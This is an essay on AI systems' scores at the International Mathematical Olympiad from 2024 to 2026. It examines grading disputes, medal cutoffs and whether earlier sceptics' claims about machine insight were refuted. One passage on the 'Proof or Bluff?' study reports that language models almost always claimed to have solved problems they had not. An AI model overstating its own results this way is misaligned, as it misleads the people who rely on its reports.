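# Whether AI Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad Was the Milestone Sceptics Had Meant

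## The contest, the medal and what AI systems scored from 2024 to 2026

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a mathematics contest for students who have not yet entered university, held every year since 1959 except 1980. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that their AI systems had scored 35 of 42 points on that year's problems, the lowest total that earned a human contestant a gold medal. AI systems do not receive medals, so "gold" here means a score at or above the cutoff for human golds in the same year. AI researchers had by then treated the contest as a grand challenge for some time, but many critics answered that it had never been the right test. Whether they were right depends in part on what the contest asks of people, how it awards medals and what the AI systems did.

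### How the contest works

Each country may send up to six contestants, who must be, roughly, under twenty. They sit two papers on consecutive days, each with three problems and lasting four and a half hours. The IMO's *Regulations* allow only writing and drawing instruments, such as rulers and compasses, in the room. The problems come from pre-university algebra, combinatorics (counting and arrangement), geometry and number theory, and none needs calculus. They are meant to be new. Countries propose them in confidence, a committee in the host country draws up a shortlist, and a Jury of the team leaders picks the six.

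The last problem of 2025 is a fair example of the genre. Evan Chen, a coach of the United States team who writes online as vEnhance (2025), says in *IMO 2024 and 2025* that he recommends it to all his friends. It asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles, of any sizes, that can be laid along the lines of a grid with 2025 rows and 2025 columns, without overlaps, so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square. *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities, reports that the naive guess is 4,048 and that one can do a lot better. Finding the better arrangement is the smaller part of the work, because a contestant must also prove that no arrangement uses fewer tiles. When MathArena, a project that tests AI models on contest problems, marked attempts at this one, it gave only one point out of seven for an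 arrangement that reached the right number.

Each solution earns a whole number of points from 0 to 7, for a maximum total of 42. The Jury approves a marking scheme for every problem before the contest. Team leaders and graders called coordinators read the scripts separately, then meet to agree on a score. Evan Chen, who coordinated one problem in 2024 and another in 2025, compares the leaders to defence attorneys and the coordinators to prosecutors, though he says the meetings are much friendlier. Partial credit can be scarce. Most scripts on his 2024 problem earned 0, 1 or 7. A total of 28 or 35 therefore usually means four or five complete proofs.

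### What a gold medal measures

The medal depends on rank. The regulations let the Jury give medals to at most half of the contestants, unless two thirds of its members vote for more, and set the ratio of gold to silver to bronze at approximately 1:2:3, so about one contestant in twelve wins gold. *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices* (Joseph Myers, 2026) describes a procedure dating from 2015 in which the leaders vote on charts that show how many medals each option would produce but not the scores, so that they are less tempted to vote for their own students. The cutoff is whichever score divides the field in acceptable proportions.

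The gold medal cutoff was 29 points in 2024 and 35 in 2025, and the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026) gives 29 for 2026. The IMO's *Results* lists cutoffs as low as 24, in 2021, and as high as 42, a perfect score, in 1987. Four complete solutions plus one point were enough for gold in 2024 and 2026, but only for silver in 2025.

Ties make the gold cutoff even less precise. The IMO's *Team Score Distribution* for 2025 lists a total of 35 at rank 27. So 26 contestants scored higher, and 46 of the 72 gold medallists scored exactly 35, the cutoff, as did both AI systems. A cutoff one point higher would have left only 26 golds. The Jury's choice gave gold to more than 11 per cent of the 630 contestants, where the ratio suggests about 8.

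Point totals also don't show how hard the solved problems were. Difficulty is usually measured on Evan Chen's MOHS scale, which runs from 5 (easy) to 50 ("brutal"). The ratings are Chen's own judgement, but Epoch AI considers them as close to an authoritative expert opinion as anyone can get. A typical IMO has two easy problems, two medium and two hard. Chen rated the six problems of 2025, in order, 5, 20, 25, 15, 15 and 50. Since 2000 only one other contest has had five problems at 25 or below, and only two other problems have been rated 50. Chen, who was a coordinator, got up at five in the morning to try problem 3, by custom one of the two hardest. He had a full solution on paper by six and knew then that the cutoffs would be high.

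In 2025, anyone who could reliably solve medium-difficulty problems could score 35 points, but the remaining seven, for problem 6, were much harder to get. The software developer Simon Willison notes that only six of the 630 contestants solved that problem completely, and another 55 earned partial credit.

### Two kinds of proof

AI systems have attempted these problems with two kinds of proof. A formal proof uses a language such as Lean, in which a computer can check every step. A natural-language proof uses ordinary mathematical prose, as the students' proofs do, and human graders have to judge it. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) explains that people have written very little formal mathematics for a system to learn from, whereas a system that works in prose has far more to learn from but can produce steps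 that look plausible and are wrong. Formal checking shows only whether a proof establishes the formal statement, so somebody must still make sure that this statement means the same thing as the exam problem.

### The scores and who graded them

| Year | System | Points (of 42) | Human gold cutoff | Left unsolved | Who graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof with AlphaGeometry 2 (Google DeepMind) | 28 | 29 | Both combinatorics problems | Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers |
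| 2025 | Experimental reasoning model (OpenAI) | 35 | 35 | Problem 6 | OpenAI's own panel of three former IMO medallists |
| 2025 | Advanced Gemini Deep Think (Google DeepMind) | 35 | 35 | Problem 6 | IMO coordinators |
| 2026 | Celia (Huawei) | 42, by the company's account | 29 | None | IMO organisers, by press accounts; no published IMO confirmation |
| 2026 | dots-note-3.0 (Xiaohongshu) | 42, by the company's account | 29 | None | IMO organisers, by the company's account; no published IMO confirmation |
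| 2026 | Four models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, run by an investor | 42 each, by his account | 29 | None | AI agents, by one press account |

Google DeepMind's entry in 2024 combined two specialised systems. AlphaProof searches for proofs in Lean using a language model coupled with AlphaZero, an algorithm that had earlier mastered chess and Go. AlphaGeometry 2 pairs a language model with a symbolic engine for geometry. People translated the problems into formal language by hand before the systems began. AlphaGeometry 2 then solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds, but the slowest solutions took up to three days, while students had nine hours for the whole contest. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one in number theory, including the hardest problem of the year's contest, which only five contestants solved. Gowers, a Fields medallist, and Myers, who had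 chaired the committee that selected that year's problems, gave all four solutions full points under the IMO's marking rules.

The 2024 total fell one point short of gold. The systems that reached gold in 2025 improved on it in points, speed and generality of method, but the hardest problem they solved was easier. Epoch AI gives the hardest problem solved in 2024 a MOHS difficulty rating of 40, well above anything the gold-scoring systems solved, because the 2025 contest had no problems rated between 25 and 50.

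OpenAI announced its 2025 result first, on Saturday 19 July. Its system was an experimental large language model, built for general reasoning, that wrote its proofs in natural language. In a post reproduced in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), Alexander Wei of OpenAI said the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, with no tools or internet access and only the official problem statements as input. Three former IMO medallists graded each proof independently and settled the scores by unanimous agreement. The model offered no solution to problem 6. All these details come from OpenAI, which ran the test itself. The company was not part of the arrangement that the IMO had made with AI developers that year, according to The Sizzle, an Australian newsletter.

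Google DeepMind had joined that arrangement, and it published on Monday 21 July. Its system, an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, was again a large language model working in natural language, and it explores several lines of solution in parallel. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report perfect marks on the same five problems within the students' time limit. They quote the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, who confirmed the 35 points and called them "a gold medal score". According to a note at the end of the announcement, the IMO found the submitted answers complete and correct but did not review the system, the process or the underlying model.

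Some of the people who graded in 2025 dispute even the word "official". *IMO 2025* (2025), a grader's memoir of the contest, calls such claims misrepresentations at best, since consulting a couple of individual coordinators is very different from grading through the contest's own channels. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* adds a scene from the closing party, where company representatives walked about with laptops and asked coordinators to evaluate scripts on the spot. The Express Tribune, by contrast, reports that IMO judges certified the results of the companies that took part. These accounts are easier to reconcile than they look. Coordinators can have read the proofs and found them correct without the marking schemes and joint meetings that fix a student's score. And both companies published their solutions, so an error in them would have been open to anyone to find. The complaint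 damages the claim of official status much more than it damages the figure of 35. (Whether the systems worked under conditions comparable to the students' is a separate dispute.)

That summer, Harmonic's model, which writes formal proofs, solved the same five problems as the gold-scoring systems, according to Epoch AI. Models already available to the public did worse. The best of them in MathArena's test, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved problem 3 when given four attempts and earned substantial partial credit on problems 4 and 5.

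The 2026 contest, in Shanghai, drew 666 contestants from 117 countries and territories, according to Singapore's Ministry of Education (2026). Two days after the closing ceremony, news broke of the first perfect scores by AI systems. Huawei claimed one for Celia, and Xiaohongshu, the company behind the social app RedNote, claimed another for dots-note-3.0. Seven human contestants also had perfect scores, according to the official scoreboard cited in The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026). *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, by the journalist Richard Chen (2026), describes Xiaohongshu's system as a large language model that is still in beta and is the lightest of its family. The press report says little about Celia beyond calling it an AI system.

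The conditions reported by The Straits Times seem stricter than those of 2025. Companies received the problems only after the students had finished, had to submit within a set time, and could not intervene while their systems worked. Xiaohongshu said it had sent its solutions to the IMO's organisers for grading and described its score as the first perfect one under the official judging process.

The IMO has published nothing to support this. Its closing statement of 20 July congratulated the contestants and thanked the coordinators, but did not mention AI (IMO, 2026). In late 2026 the newest item on its *News* page was dated 24 July, and no item there confirmed an AI score. In 2025 Dolinar's words had appeared in Google DeepMind's announcement. For now, the two perfect scores are company claims about a grading process that the IMO has not publicly vouched for. That is no reason to think them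 false, but they have weaker backing than Google DeepMind's 35.

The other perfect scores of 2026 have even weaker support. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the problems to four models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Axiom Math, plus Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, and reported 42 points for each. According to the Romanian newspaper Jurnalul (2026), AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude graded the answers, so one of the four companies being tested would also have supplied the grader. Jurnalul is not a strong source, as it gives the wrong year for Google DeepMind's silver-medal score. Das also ran the models after the contest, when the problems were public. Perfect scores for six systems, reported by three separate parties (Huawei, Xiaohongshu and Das), make it likely that leading systems could solve the whole paper by July 2026, but they do not amount to six independent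 gradings.

If the scores hold, they avoid one difficulty with the 2025 golds. Human contestants found the 2026 paper harder, and only 55 of the 666 scored 29 points or more. A perfect score also doesn't depend on where the Jury sets the gold-medal cutoff.

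## What was said about insight and creativity before the gold

People who doubted before July 2025 that a machine could win gold at the IMO made four kinds of claim. Some thought machines could never have the insight the problems require (an impossibility claim). Others thought only that machines did not have it yet (a not-yet claim), or were unlikely to have it by a stated date (a timing claim). Still others thought that success in the contest, whenever it came, would not show much about mathematical ability (a significance claim).

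A gold-medal score refutes the claim that AI cannot solve such contest problems, and it refutes a prediction about timing if it comes earlier than predicted. A claim that AI could not yet solve them was about the systems of its day, so a later success cannot make it false, though it does show how long the claim stayed true. The score alone also cannot refute a claim about what contest success signifies, because that requires looking at what the same systems can do outside the contest.

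### Kevin Buzzard changes his mind

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and a gold medallist at the 1987 IMO, left the longest record of dated remarks. In April 2019, he laughed when the question of whether computers could do IMO problems came up at AITP, a conference on AI and theorem proving. That September, he recalled his reaction on the online forum for Lean users: "Clearly computers are a million miles from this." He was writing in a thread titled *IMO Grand Challenge*, which Leonardo de Moura (2019), the creator of Lean, had opened to announce a project to build an AI system that could win gold.

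Buzzard's most dismissive remark recalled an earlier opinion that he was already giving up. Forum members had written some IMO solutions in Lean, and several had turned out to be very straightforward. He knew of an algorithm for geometry problems. Daniel Selsam, a Microsoft researcher and a founder of the Grand Challenge, had suggested to him that machine learning might manage the short, ingenious proofs typical of olympiad inequalities. Buzzard still considered gold "a very very lofty ambition", but it would not surprise him if a program solved the occasional question.

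In September 2020, Quanta Magazine's *At the Math Olympiad, Computers Prepare to Go for the Gold* used Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes to explain a flash of insight. The proof begins by multiplying all the known primes together and adding 1. Dividing the result by any of those primes leaves a remainder of 1, so its prime factors must be new. "You cannot get computers to get that idea," said Buzzard, and the journalist added, "At least, not yet."

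In context, the quotation is hard to read as a claim of impossibility, though on its own it is one. Buzzard belonged to the Grand Challenge team, and people do not usually join a team to attempt something they believe cannot be done. A few paragraphs later, he also explains how a computer might have a brilliant idea, by having thousands of ideas and rejecting them until it stumbles on the right one. The article does call the opening step of an IMO solution hard for AI "if not impossible", but that phrase is the journalist's and refers to the AI of 2020.

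Euclid's idea is also a poor test of a machine, because it is some 2,300 years old and appears in many textbooks. A language model can repeat it from its training data, so nobody can now tell whether the model would have thought of it unaided.

The same article has a better example, problem 5 of 1987, from the contest where Buzzard won his medal. Contestants had to prove that, for any whole number n from 3 upwards, there are n points in the plane such that the distance between any two is irrational and any three form a genuine triangle with rational area. One solution puts the points at (1, 1), (2, 4), (3, 9) and so on, along the parabola y = x². No straight line meets a parabola more than twice, so any three of the points form a genuine triangle. Their coordinates are whole numbers, so the triangle's area is a whole number of halves, which is rational. The distance between the points with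 first coordinates a and b is |a − b| times the square root of 1 + (a + b)², which is irrational because a positive square plus 1 is never a square. The insight is to think of using a parabola, and the rest of the proof is routine.

Some people who were not doubters also believed that contest problems require insight and creativity. Scientific American's *AI Does Math as Well as Math Olympians* (2024) explained that IMO problems interest AI researchers because they have short, elegant solutions but "require a lot of creativity". Quanta Magazine's 2020 article held that a system that excelled at the IMO would have matched an important dimension of human cognition. Selsam was more careful, telling the magazine that he considered olympiad problems the hardest kind that clever people can learn to solve "somewhat reliably". If people can learn to solve them, then part of what looks like inspiration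 is technique, and a machine might learn it too. But he thought the task was harder than Go, because a mathematician has to find the best game before looking for the best move. De Moura guessed that Lean would "probably get a zero" if it entered that year.

Optimists had a poor record of their own. In a survey of computer discovery in pure mathematics, Colton (2007) quotes a 1958 prediction by Herbert Simon and Allen Newell that within ten years a computer would "discover and prove an important mathematical theorem". Colton was still measuring the field against that prediction nearly forty years after its 1968 deadline.

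### The silver-medal score and the word "creative"

Timothy Gowers, the Fields medallist who helped to grade Google DeepMind's entry in 2024, was not a sceptic on principle either. Ganesalingam and Gowers (2013) wrote a program meant to mirror the way mathematicians think, and hoped that its successors would solve problems that no fully automatic prover had solved. In an undated talk, *What are the prospects for automatic theorem proving?*, Gowers speculated about programming a computer to solve problems that "for the moment" need human ingenuity. But he argued that the field had reached an impasse, and that to get beyond it researchers would have to return to imitating how people find proofs, instead of relying on a computer's speed and memory.

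Gowers's doubts about AlphaProof were narrow. He told Quach (2024), in *Google DeepMind AI system reaches milestone in global math contest*, that mathematicians have to find "magic keys" that unlock a problem, and that he had expected this to be "probably a bit beyond" the system. He dropped that doubt after reading its solutions and seeing that it had found such keys once or twice. In Google DeepMind's announcement, he called one of its constructions non-obvious and "well beyond what I thought was state of the art". He also came closer than anyone else in the debate to saying what would count as evidence of insight. It would be a construction that unlocks the problem but is not obvious from it.

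Po-Shen Loh, who coached the United States IMO team for ten years, thought much the same about a different system, ChatGPT. In *ChatGPT's great at maths?*, a newspaper article probably from 2024, Ma reports that Loh rated its mathematics as equal to that of the top 0.1 per cent of the secondary school students he had taught, but said it still could not brainstorm creative solutions to unfamiliar problems (the wording is the newspaper's). Like Buzzard, Loh was also helping people to build what he had said was missing. He was an adviser to the AIMO Prize, which Carnegie Mellon University describes as a $10 million fund to spur the creation of a publicly shared AI model capable of IMO gold.

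Google DeepMind's researchers were less reserved about creativity. By February 2025, AlphaGeometry 2 had solved 42 of the 50 geometry problems set at the IMO from 2000 to 2024. In their report on the system, Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues wrote that geometry experts and IMO medallists considered many AlphaGeometry solutions to show "superhuman creativity". They also conceded that most AI systems still struggled with a fundamental understanding of points, lines and circles.

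In *AlphaGeometry2*, an article of 17 February 2025, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis objected to both words. They are well-known critics of inflated claims about AI, but they called the work very impressive and accepted that some of the solutions were ingenious and apparently new. They preferred to call these solutions novel or different, and saw "no reason at all" for "superhuman". They also noted that the report named only three candidates for the description.

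Their larger complaint was about AlphaGeometry 2's range. Many easy geometry problems that a strong high school student would solve cannot be written in its symbolic language. When the researchers tried to translate the 50 IMO problems automatically instead of by hand, the translation worked for 30, so a system that started from the English text could have solved at most 60 per cent. Marcus and Davis concluded that a strong result on a narrow benchmark is not evidence of a full understanding of the subject, a significance claim made five months before the gold. They also made a not-yet claim, that a combination of AlphaGeometry 2 and the best general AI systems of the day would still fall far short of a mathematically talented high school student in geometry.

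The two sides argued about creativity without either saying what a solution would have to contain to be creative and not merely novel, so no further contest result could settle the matter. The complaint about the system's range is better because anyone can check it by writing down a problem the system cannot express.

An earlier post, *Is AlphaGeometry a dead end?*, apparently by the mathematician Michael Harris, makes a related point about the first AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind unveiled in January 2024. The company announced a growing ability to "discover and verify new knowledge", so Harris expected surprising insights into geometry. He found instead that the new knowledge stayed within the Euclidean framework that schools have taught for over two thousand years.

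Davis also expressed his doubts in a poem, *AI and the International Mathematical Olympiad*. In it he writes that mathematicians credit their thoughts to some kind of "intuition", that nobody has a good theory of what this means, and that there is no sign that any such machine has attained it. The poem is undated, but it describes a claim that a team had "lately" made for a pair of AI systems that needed manual translation. That fits the silver-medal entry of July 2024 but not the single, prose-writing models of July 2025. Davis's *End Notes* to the collection refer readers to his article with Marcus for a prose version of the same points. The poem was therefore very likely written between the two contests, though it could have come before or after the article.

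The ending deserves more attention than the jibe about intuition. Davis declines to guess how long people will stay ahead: "Forever? For a century? A decade? Maybe less?" He doesn't claim that machines can never catch up, or predict when they might. No result could therefore prove him wrong, which is less of a strength in a critic than it may seem.

David Silver, a vice president at Google DeepMind, also commented on the significance of the silver-medal result on the day it was announced. He told Quach that good mathematicians do a lot more than solve problems, because they also pose questions and invent new fields. He said AlphaProof was not adding to the body of human mathematical knowledge, and that doing so would take many more breakthroughs. Silver's own company had built AlphaProof, so he had little reason to belittle the result to protect an earlier prediction.

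### Proof or Bluff?

The systems that impressed Gowers were specialised, and general language models did far worse. InfoQ (2025) reported in February that models such as OpenAI's o1 could solve none of the 50 geometry problems on which AlphaGeometry 2 had done so well. The most thorough test of such models before the gold came in March. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave them the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a national contest in the same format as the IMO.

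Petrov and colleagues' test avoided two weaknesses of earlier ones. Many earlier tests checked only a final number, which a model can get right by guessing or faulty reasoning. And if the problems were old, their solutions might already have been in the training data, which is why many people regard fresh problems as the most reliable test, as Castelvecchi (2025) notes in *Google’s AI Can Beat the Smartest High Schoolers in Math*. The team ran the models within hours of the problems' release, asked for complete proofs, and collected four attempts at every problem from each model. Four experienced olympiad contestants graded the proofs, two to a problem, using marking schemes they had written.

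The models averaged fewer than 2 points out of 42, the mathematician Floris van Doorn reported on the Lean forum on 1 April, in a thread called *Proof or Bluff* (van Doorn, 2025). By the next day another member had reported 25 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was then brand new. A later revision of the paper covers eleven models. A version of DeepSeek-R1 dated 28 May had the best average, 12.6 points, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 10.3, o3 with 9.1 and o4-mini with 8.0. The other seven averaged 2.0 or less.

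Even these averages overstate the models' ability. The leading model earned nearly all its points on the two easiest problems, with full marks on problem 1 at every attempt and an average of 5.3 on problem 4. On the other four combined, it averaged less than half a point.

The paper lists "a lack of creativity" among the causes of failure, which is the nearest thing to a measurement of insight from before the gold. Graders classified the first error in each failed proof as faulty logic, an unproven or false assumption, a slip in algebra or arithmetic, or a failure of creativity, which meant that the whole strategy was wrong because the model had not found the right approach. For example, Problem 3 is a game between two players called Alice and Bob, and most models argued from the outset that Bob wins, when Alice has a winning strategy. Many models also tried the same wrong strategy at every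 attempt.

The commonest errors, however, were errors of logic. The models skipped essential steps, or called them trivial, or assumed that a pattern in small cases would continue forever. They almost always claimed to have solved the problem, whereas human contestants usually know when they have not. So the results are better evidence that the models could not prove things than that they could not think of them. (The two are not fully separable, since a leap of logic may be what a solver writes when the idea is missing.)

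The geometry problem shows that a score can reveal little about insight. Only 9 of the 44 attempts at it succeeded, all by long algebraic calculation without any of the geometric ideas a person might admire. Petrov and colleagues found this particularly concerning, but the calculations earned the marks, as they would have for a student.

*Proof or Bluff?* concludes that the results are "compelling evidence" of severe limitations and that "substantial advances will be necessary" before models can meet the demands of high-level problem solving, but it gives no date. Four months after the exam, two language models had gold-medal scores at a harder contest. This did not refute the conclusion, which was about what publicly available models could not yet do, and the public models still fell short of gold in July. Whether the July systems needed substantial advances is difficult to judge from outside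 the companies. The paper's readers had reason to be surprised, because they had learned about the public models and could easily assume that no better ones existed. Epoch AI, too, in *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?*, published shortly before the contest, described all AI systems as lacking creativity.

### What the Lean forum concluded

Some readers drew a bolder conclusion than the paper's own. Van Doorn thought the scores supported his earlier argument that complicated mathematical reasoning needs a trusted verifier such as Lean. He was not sure how strong the argument was, since new techniques might bring much better results. Buzzard agreed with him, saying that the language-model answers he had seen to problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate contest, had been "abysmal", while DeepMind had used Lean to earn its respectable IMO score. Oliver Nash, another member,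 also preferred proof checkers but warned against dismissing language models. He pointed out that the USAMO is so hard that many capable mathematicians without olympiad training would also do dismally.

The clearest error in the forecasts of April 2025 was about method, not creativity. Both gold-scoring language models wrote their proofs in ordinary prose, and OpenAI says its model used no tools. A verifier may have helped during training, but the models did not need one to write correct proofs in the exam. Harmonic's formal proofs in Lean did equally well, so Lean worked but was not required. Gowers's older view that progress would depend on imitating how people find proofs is harder to judge, because language models learn from human writing, but nobody designed their reasoning step by step on a human model.

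In the same thread, a claim about what models could not yet do became outdated in about two weeks. On 2 April, Jireh Loreaux wrote that he always asked language models to prove a standard theorem of topology, that a sequentially compact metric space is compact. They had always failed, which he found hilarious because the proof must have been in their training data many times. On 17 April, another member reported that the new o4-mini had got it right.

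Buzzard had moved on to a different doubt. In the thread *IMO results from Google DeepMind* (Wieser, 2024), he responded to the silver-medal score in July 2024 by joking that the system had taken three days over one problem. Five minutes later he offered congratulations, writing that the result "hammers SOTA" (the state of the art). In April 2025 he called *Proof or Bluff?* a far more accurate guide to the ability of language models than tests that ask for a numerical answer, but complained that even this paper tested "Olympiad math" and not real mathematics.

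Buzzard set out his reasons on 29 May 2025, seven weeks before the gold, in *Current state of AI for Mathematics and what could come*, a thread that Anh Nguyễn (2025) started. Nguyễn had written that AlphaProof "crushed" the IMO problems. Buzzard answered that a schoolchild can solve these problems and that they are "born solved". David Michael Roberts took this to mean that the setters choose problems that can be solved with standard techniques, plus some reverse engineering of the clever idea they used to disguise the solution. Buzzard added that AI trains on known ideas and so can find proofs based on them, but he asked how it would get from there to unknown ideas. People have had decisive new ideas throughout history, he wrote, and in his opinion nobody had yet seen a machine have one.

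Those who replied questioned the weak step in this argument, from how a system learns to what it can produce. Damiano Testa remarked that humans don't do magic either. Alex Meiburg thought it "overly reductive" to say that the systems only look through their training data, because machine learning can generalise, though not always as expected. He said that a system trained on textbooks would probably make a bad mathematician, but one trained on the process of discovery should make discoveries. Joseph Myers said this would be difficult in practice because most of the discarded ideas have vanished from a paper by the time it is public, leaving little record of the process to train on. Jason Rute doubted that AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis but expected it to prove some theorems that people cannot.

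Buzzard called it a "ridiculous idea right now" that computers could do interesting new mathematics autonomously, but he wrote that things might change, and he worked on formal mathematics partly because he hoped they would. He thought AI systems were "a year or two at least" from reliably proving theorems on their own. Apart from the bets and formal forecasts of the period, few such doubts came with a timescale. His was loose, since he did not specify which theorems he meant or how reliable a system would have to be.

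### How many people said "never"

In November 2023, David Renshaw (2023) wrote in *AI Math Olympiad Prize*, a Lean forum thread about the AIMO Prize, that a lot of people were saying "it's just never going to happen" and that part of the point was to prove them wrong. He didn't name any of them, and nobody in the thread asked who they were. His remark is fair evidence that the opinion was circulating, but it doesn't show who held it, why they held it, or whether they meant "never" literally.

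The only claim of impossibility that comes with an argument is in a reader's comment on the article about AlphaGeometry 2 in Marcus's newsletter. The reader starts from a theorem of mathematical logic, that no algorithm can solve all the problems of number theory, and concludes that mathematics in general requires "non-algorithmic creativity".

The theorem is sound, but the conclusion does not apply to the IMO, where every problem has a solution that its setters already know. A program that wrote out all possible formal proofs, starting with the shortest, could in principle find one without any creativity, though in practice it would take absurdly long. People don't have a method that solves every problem in number theory either. For contest problems, the serious question was always whether a machine could find the right idea fast enough, which is how Buzzard put it in 2020 when he imagined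 a computer working through thousands of bad ideas. If someone insists that a machine that finds the parabola has still had no insight, no score could count for or against that claim.

| Date | Who said it, and where | What they claimed | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019, recalled that September | Buzzard, in de Moura's thread | Computers are "a million miles" from IMO problems | Not-yet, already softening |
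| September 2020 | Buzzard, in Quanta Magazine | "You cannot get computers to get that idea" (Euclid's) | Not-yet, in context |
| November 2023 | Unnamed people, according to Renshaw | AI gold is "never going to happen" | Impossibility, second-hand |
| 2024 or later | Apparently Harris, in *Is AlphaGeometry a dead end?* | The "new knowledge" stays within Euclidean geometry | Significance |
| Probably 2024 | Loh, according to Ma | ChatGPT cannot brainstorm creative solutions to unfamiliar problems | Not-yet |
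| July 2024 | Gowers, in Quach | Finding "magic keys" had seemed a bit beyond AlphaProof | Not-yet, withdrawn |
| July 2024 | Silver, in Quach | Good mathematicians do much more than solve problems | Significance |
| Probably between July 2024 and July 2025 | Davis | No sign of "intuition" in such machines; no guess for how long | Not-yet |
| February 2025 | Marcus and Davis | Success on a narrow benchmark is not mastery of geometry | Significance |
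| February 2025 or later | A reader of Marcus's newsletter | Mathematics in general needs non-algorithmic creativity | Impossibility |
| March 2025 | Petrov and colleagues | Olympiad-level proof will take substantial advances | Not-yet |
| April 2025 | van Doorn, with Buzzard agreeing | Complicated reasoning needs a trusted verifier | Not-yet, with a condition |
| May 2025 | Buzzard, in Nguyễn's thread | IMO problems are "born solved"; machines have shown no new ideas | Significance and not-yet |

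That makes two impossibility claims, one of them hearsay about unnamed people and the other about mathematics as a whole. None of the named mathematicians and critics in the table held that a machine could never solve contest problems. Buzzard seems to have held this only if one reads his sentence about Euclid without the rest of the interview. The count leaves out the older philosophical debate about machine thought, to which Hubert Dreyfus, Roger Penrose and Douglas Hofstadter contributed.

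The 2025 results still came as a shock. In April 2026, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* recalled that few mathematicians had expected the programs "to get that good that quickly". Even people who had never thought such results impossible could be surprised by the speed.

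## Thresholds written down in advance and how they resolved

Before July 2025, some people had written down what would count as success for AI at the olympiad or how likely they thought success was, and one of them had also said how much it would change his mind. The gold-medal scores of 2025 met most of these thresholds in spirit, but whether they met them exactly depends on the detailed conditions.

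### The rules of the Grand Challenge

The IMO Grand Challenge, which de Moura announced in 2019, came with proposed rules. The AI would receive each problem as a formal statement in Lean and return a formal proof. Lean's kernel, the core program that checks each step, had to verify the proof within ten minutes, roughly how long a human judge spends on a student's solution. The AI would have 4.5 hours for each set of three problems, with unlimited computing power but no internet. It could earn no partial credit. It also had to be open-source, easy to reproduce and public before the first day of the contest. The founders called the rules "only a preliminary proposal".

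The thresholds written down in advance came with little explanation of what a win would prove. Rute (2021), in *The Aim and Timeline IMO Grand Challenge*, began by quoting Selsam's aim of making the challenge the ImageNet of the 2020s, and then asked how the contest would work. ImageNet was an image-recognition benchmark that had helped set the direction of AI research. Selsam wanted a good target for research and did not present the challenge as a test of insight.

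The two best-known systems of 2025, from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, broke the Grand Challenge's rules because they wrote prose instead of Lean and were neither open-source nor public before the contest. Harmonic's system came closer to meeting the rules. *Aristotle* (2025) reports formally verified solutions to five of the six problems, worth 35 points without any partial credit. Harmonic's staff translated the problem statements into Lean by hand, but the Grand Challenge would have supplied formal statements anyway.

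All three systems failed the release rule. A prediction market, *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025), required much less than open source, only that some people outside the laboratory could run the system on the problems once these were online. The market resolved "no" on 29 July.

Selsam, a founder of the challenge, had already said that he would not insist on either of the broken rules. In 2021 Rute remarked that if a team "(miraculously)" produced solutions in natural language, the details of the rules would hardly matter. Selsam answered that this would be "absolutely amazing" and that he bet the committee would agree the challenge had been won. He still thought the open-source rule ideal, but said it might not be feasible if the winner was one organisation's billion-dollar neural network, in which case the rules would have to change. This was his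 guess about the committee, not a ruling, but he made it four years before the result, so it was not an excuse invented for OpenAI.

Selsam wanted openness so that the winning technology would advance science as much as possible, and the 2025 systems did little for that purpose. They did meet his other request, that nobody "over-claim" before doing well on a fresh IMO. In the same thread, Scott Morrison, another forum member, had suggested a lower bar to begin with, saying he would be extremely impressed by any system that could convincingly score a single point out of 42.

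### Open systems in 2026

A year later, the release rule was much closer to being met. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system built on Nemotron, Nvidia's family of models. According to the paper, the system took part officially in the 2026 contest, where official IMO graders marked every proof, and had 30 points when time ran out, one more than the gold cutoff. It earned full marks on four problems and one point each on problems 3 and 6.

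A student with 30 points won gold in 2026. The Grand Challenge's rule against partial credit removes the two single points, which leaves the same scripts with 28 points, a silver. The rule was harsher in 2026 than in 2025. The 2026 cutoff was 29, so a student with four complete solutions needed only one more point for gold, while the rule required a fifth complete solution. The paper also appeared in September, two months after the contest.

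The Nemotron paper reports that two AI-based evaluations gave credit on problems 3 and 6 where the official graders, marking the same proofs, gave one point. This is a reason for caution about several other claims of gold that summer by open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, because those claims rest on AI graders. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026), from a company that makes coding software, reports 35 points for Kimi K3 and 30 for DeepSeek V4 Flash, the latter for 12 cents. Cline ran each model several times and kept its best score on each problem. If only complete solutions count, Kimi K3 has 28 points and DeepSeek V4 Flash 21, so neither reaches gold.

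The software around a model also makes a large difference to its score. In the *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026), the open-weight GLM 5.2 scored 20.7 points in its maker's coding agent and 32.0 in the AutoFyn system, with no change to the model. AI systems again audited the proofs, though three past IMO medallists reviewed the audits.

Formal proofs avoid the problems with graders. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) reports that an open-source agent proved all six 2026 problems in Lean, under a rule that gave zero for anything incomplete, and did so again using the open-weight model Kimi K3. This matches the Grand Challenge's format and exceeds the score it required. But the agent worked from formal statements that the company Axiom Math had prepared after the contest, when the problems were already public, and the paper is dated October. None of these systems is known to have met every clause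 of the challenge, and the main one missing is public release before the contest's first day. An open system released before the 2027 contest could meet the challenge's literal terms.

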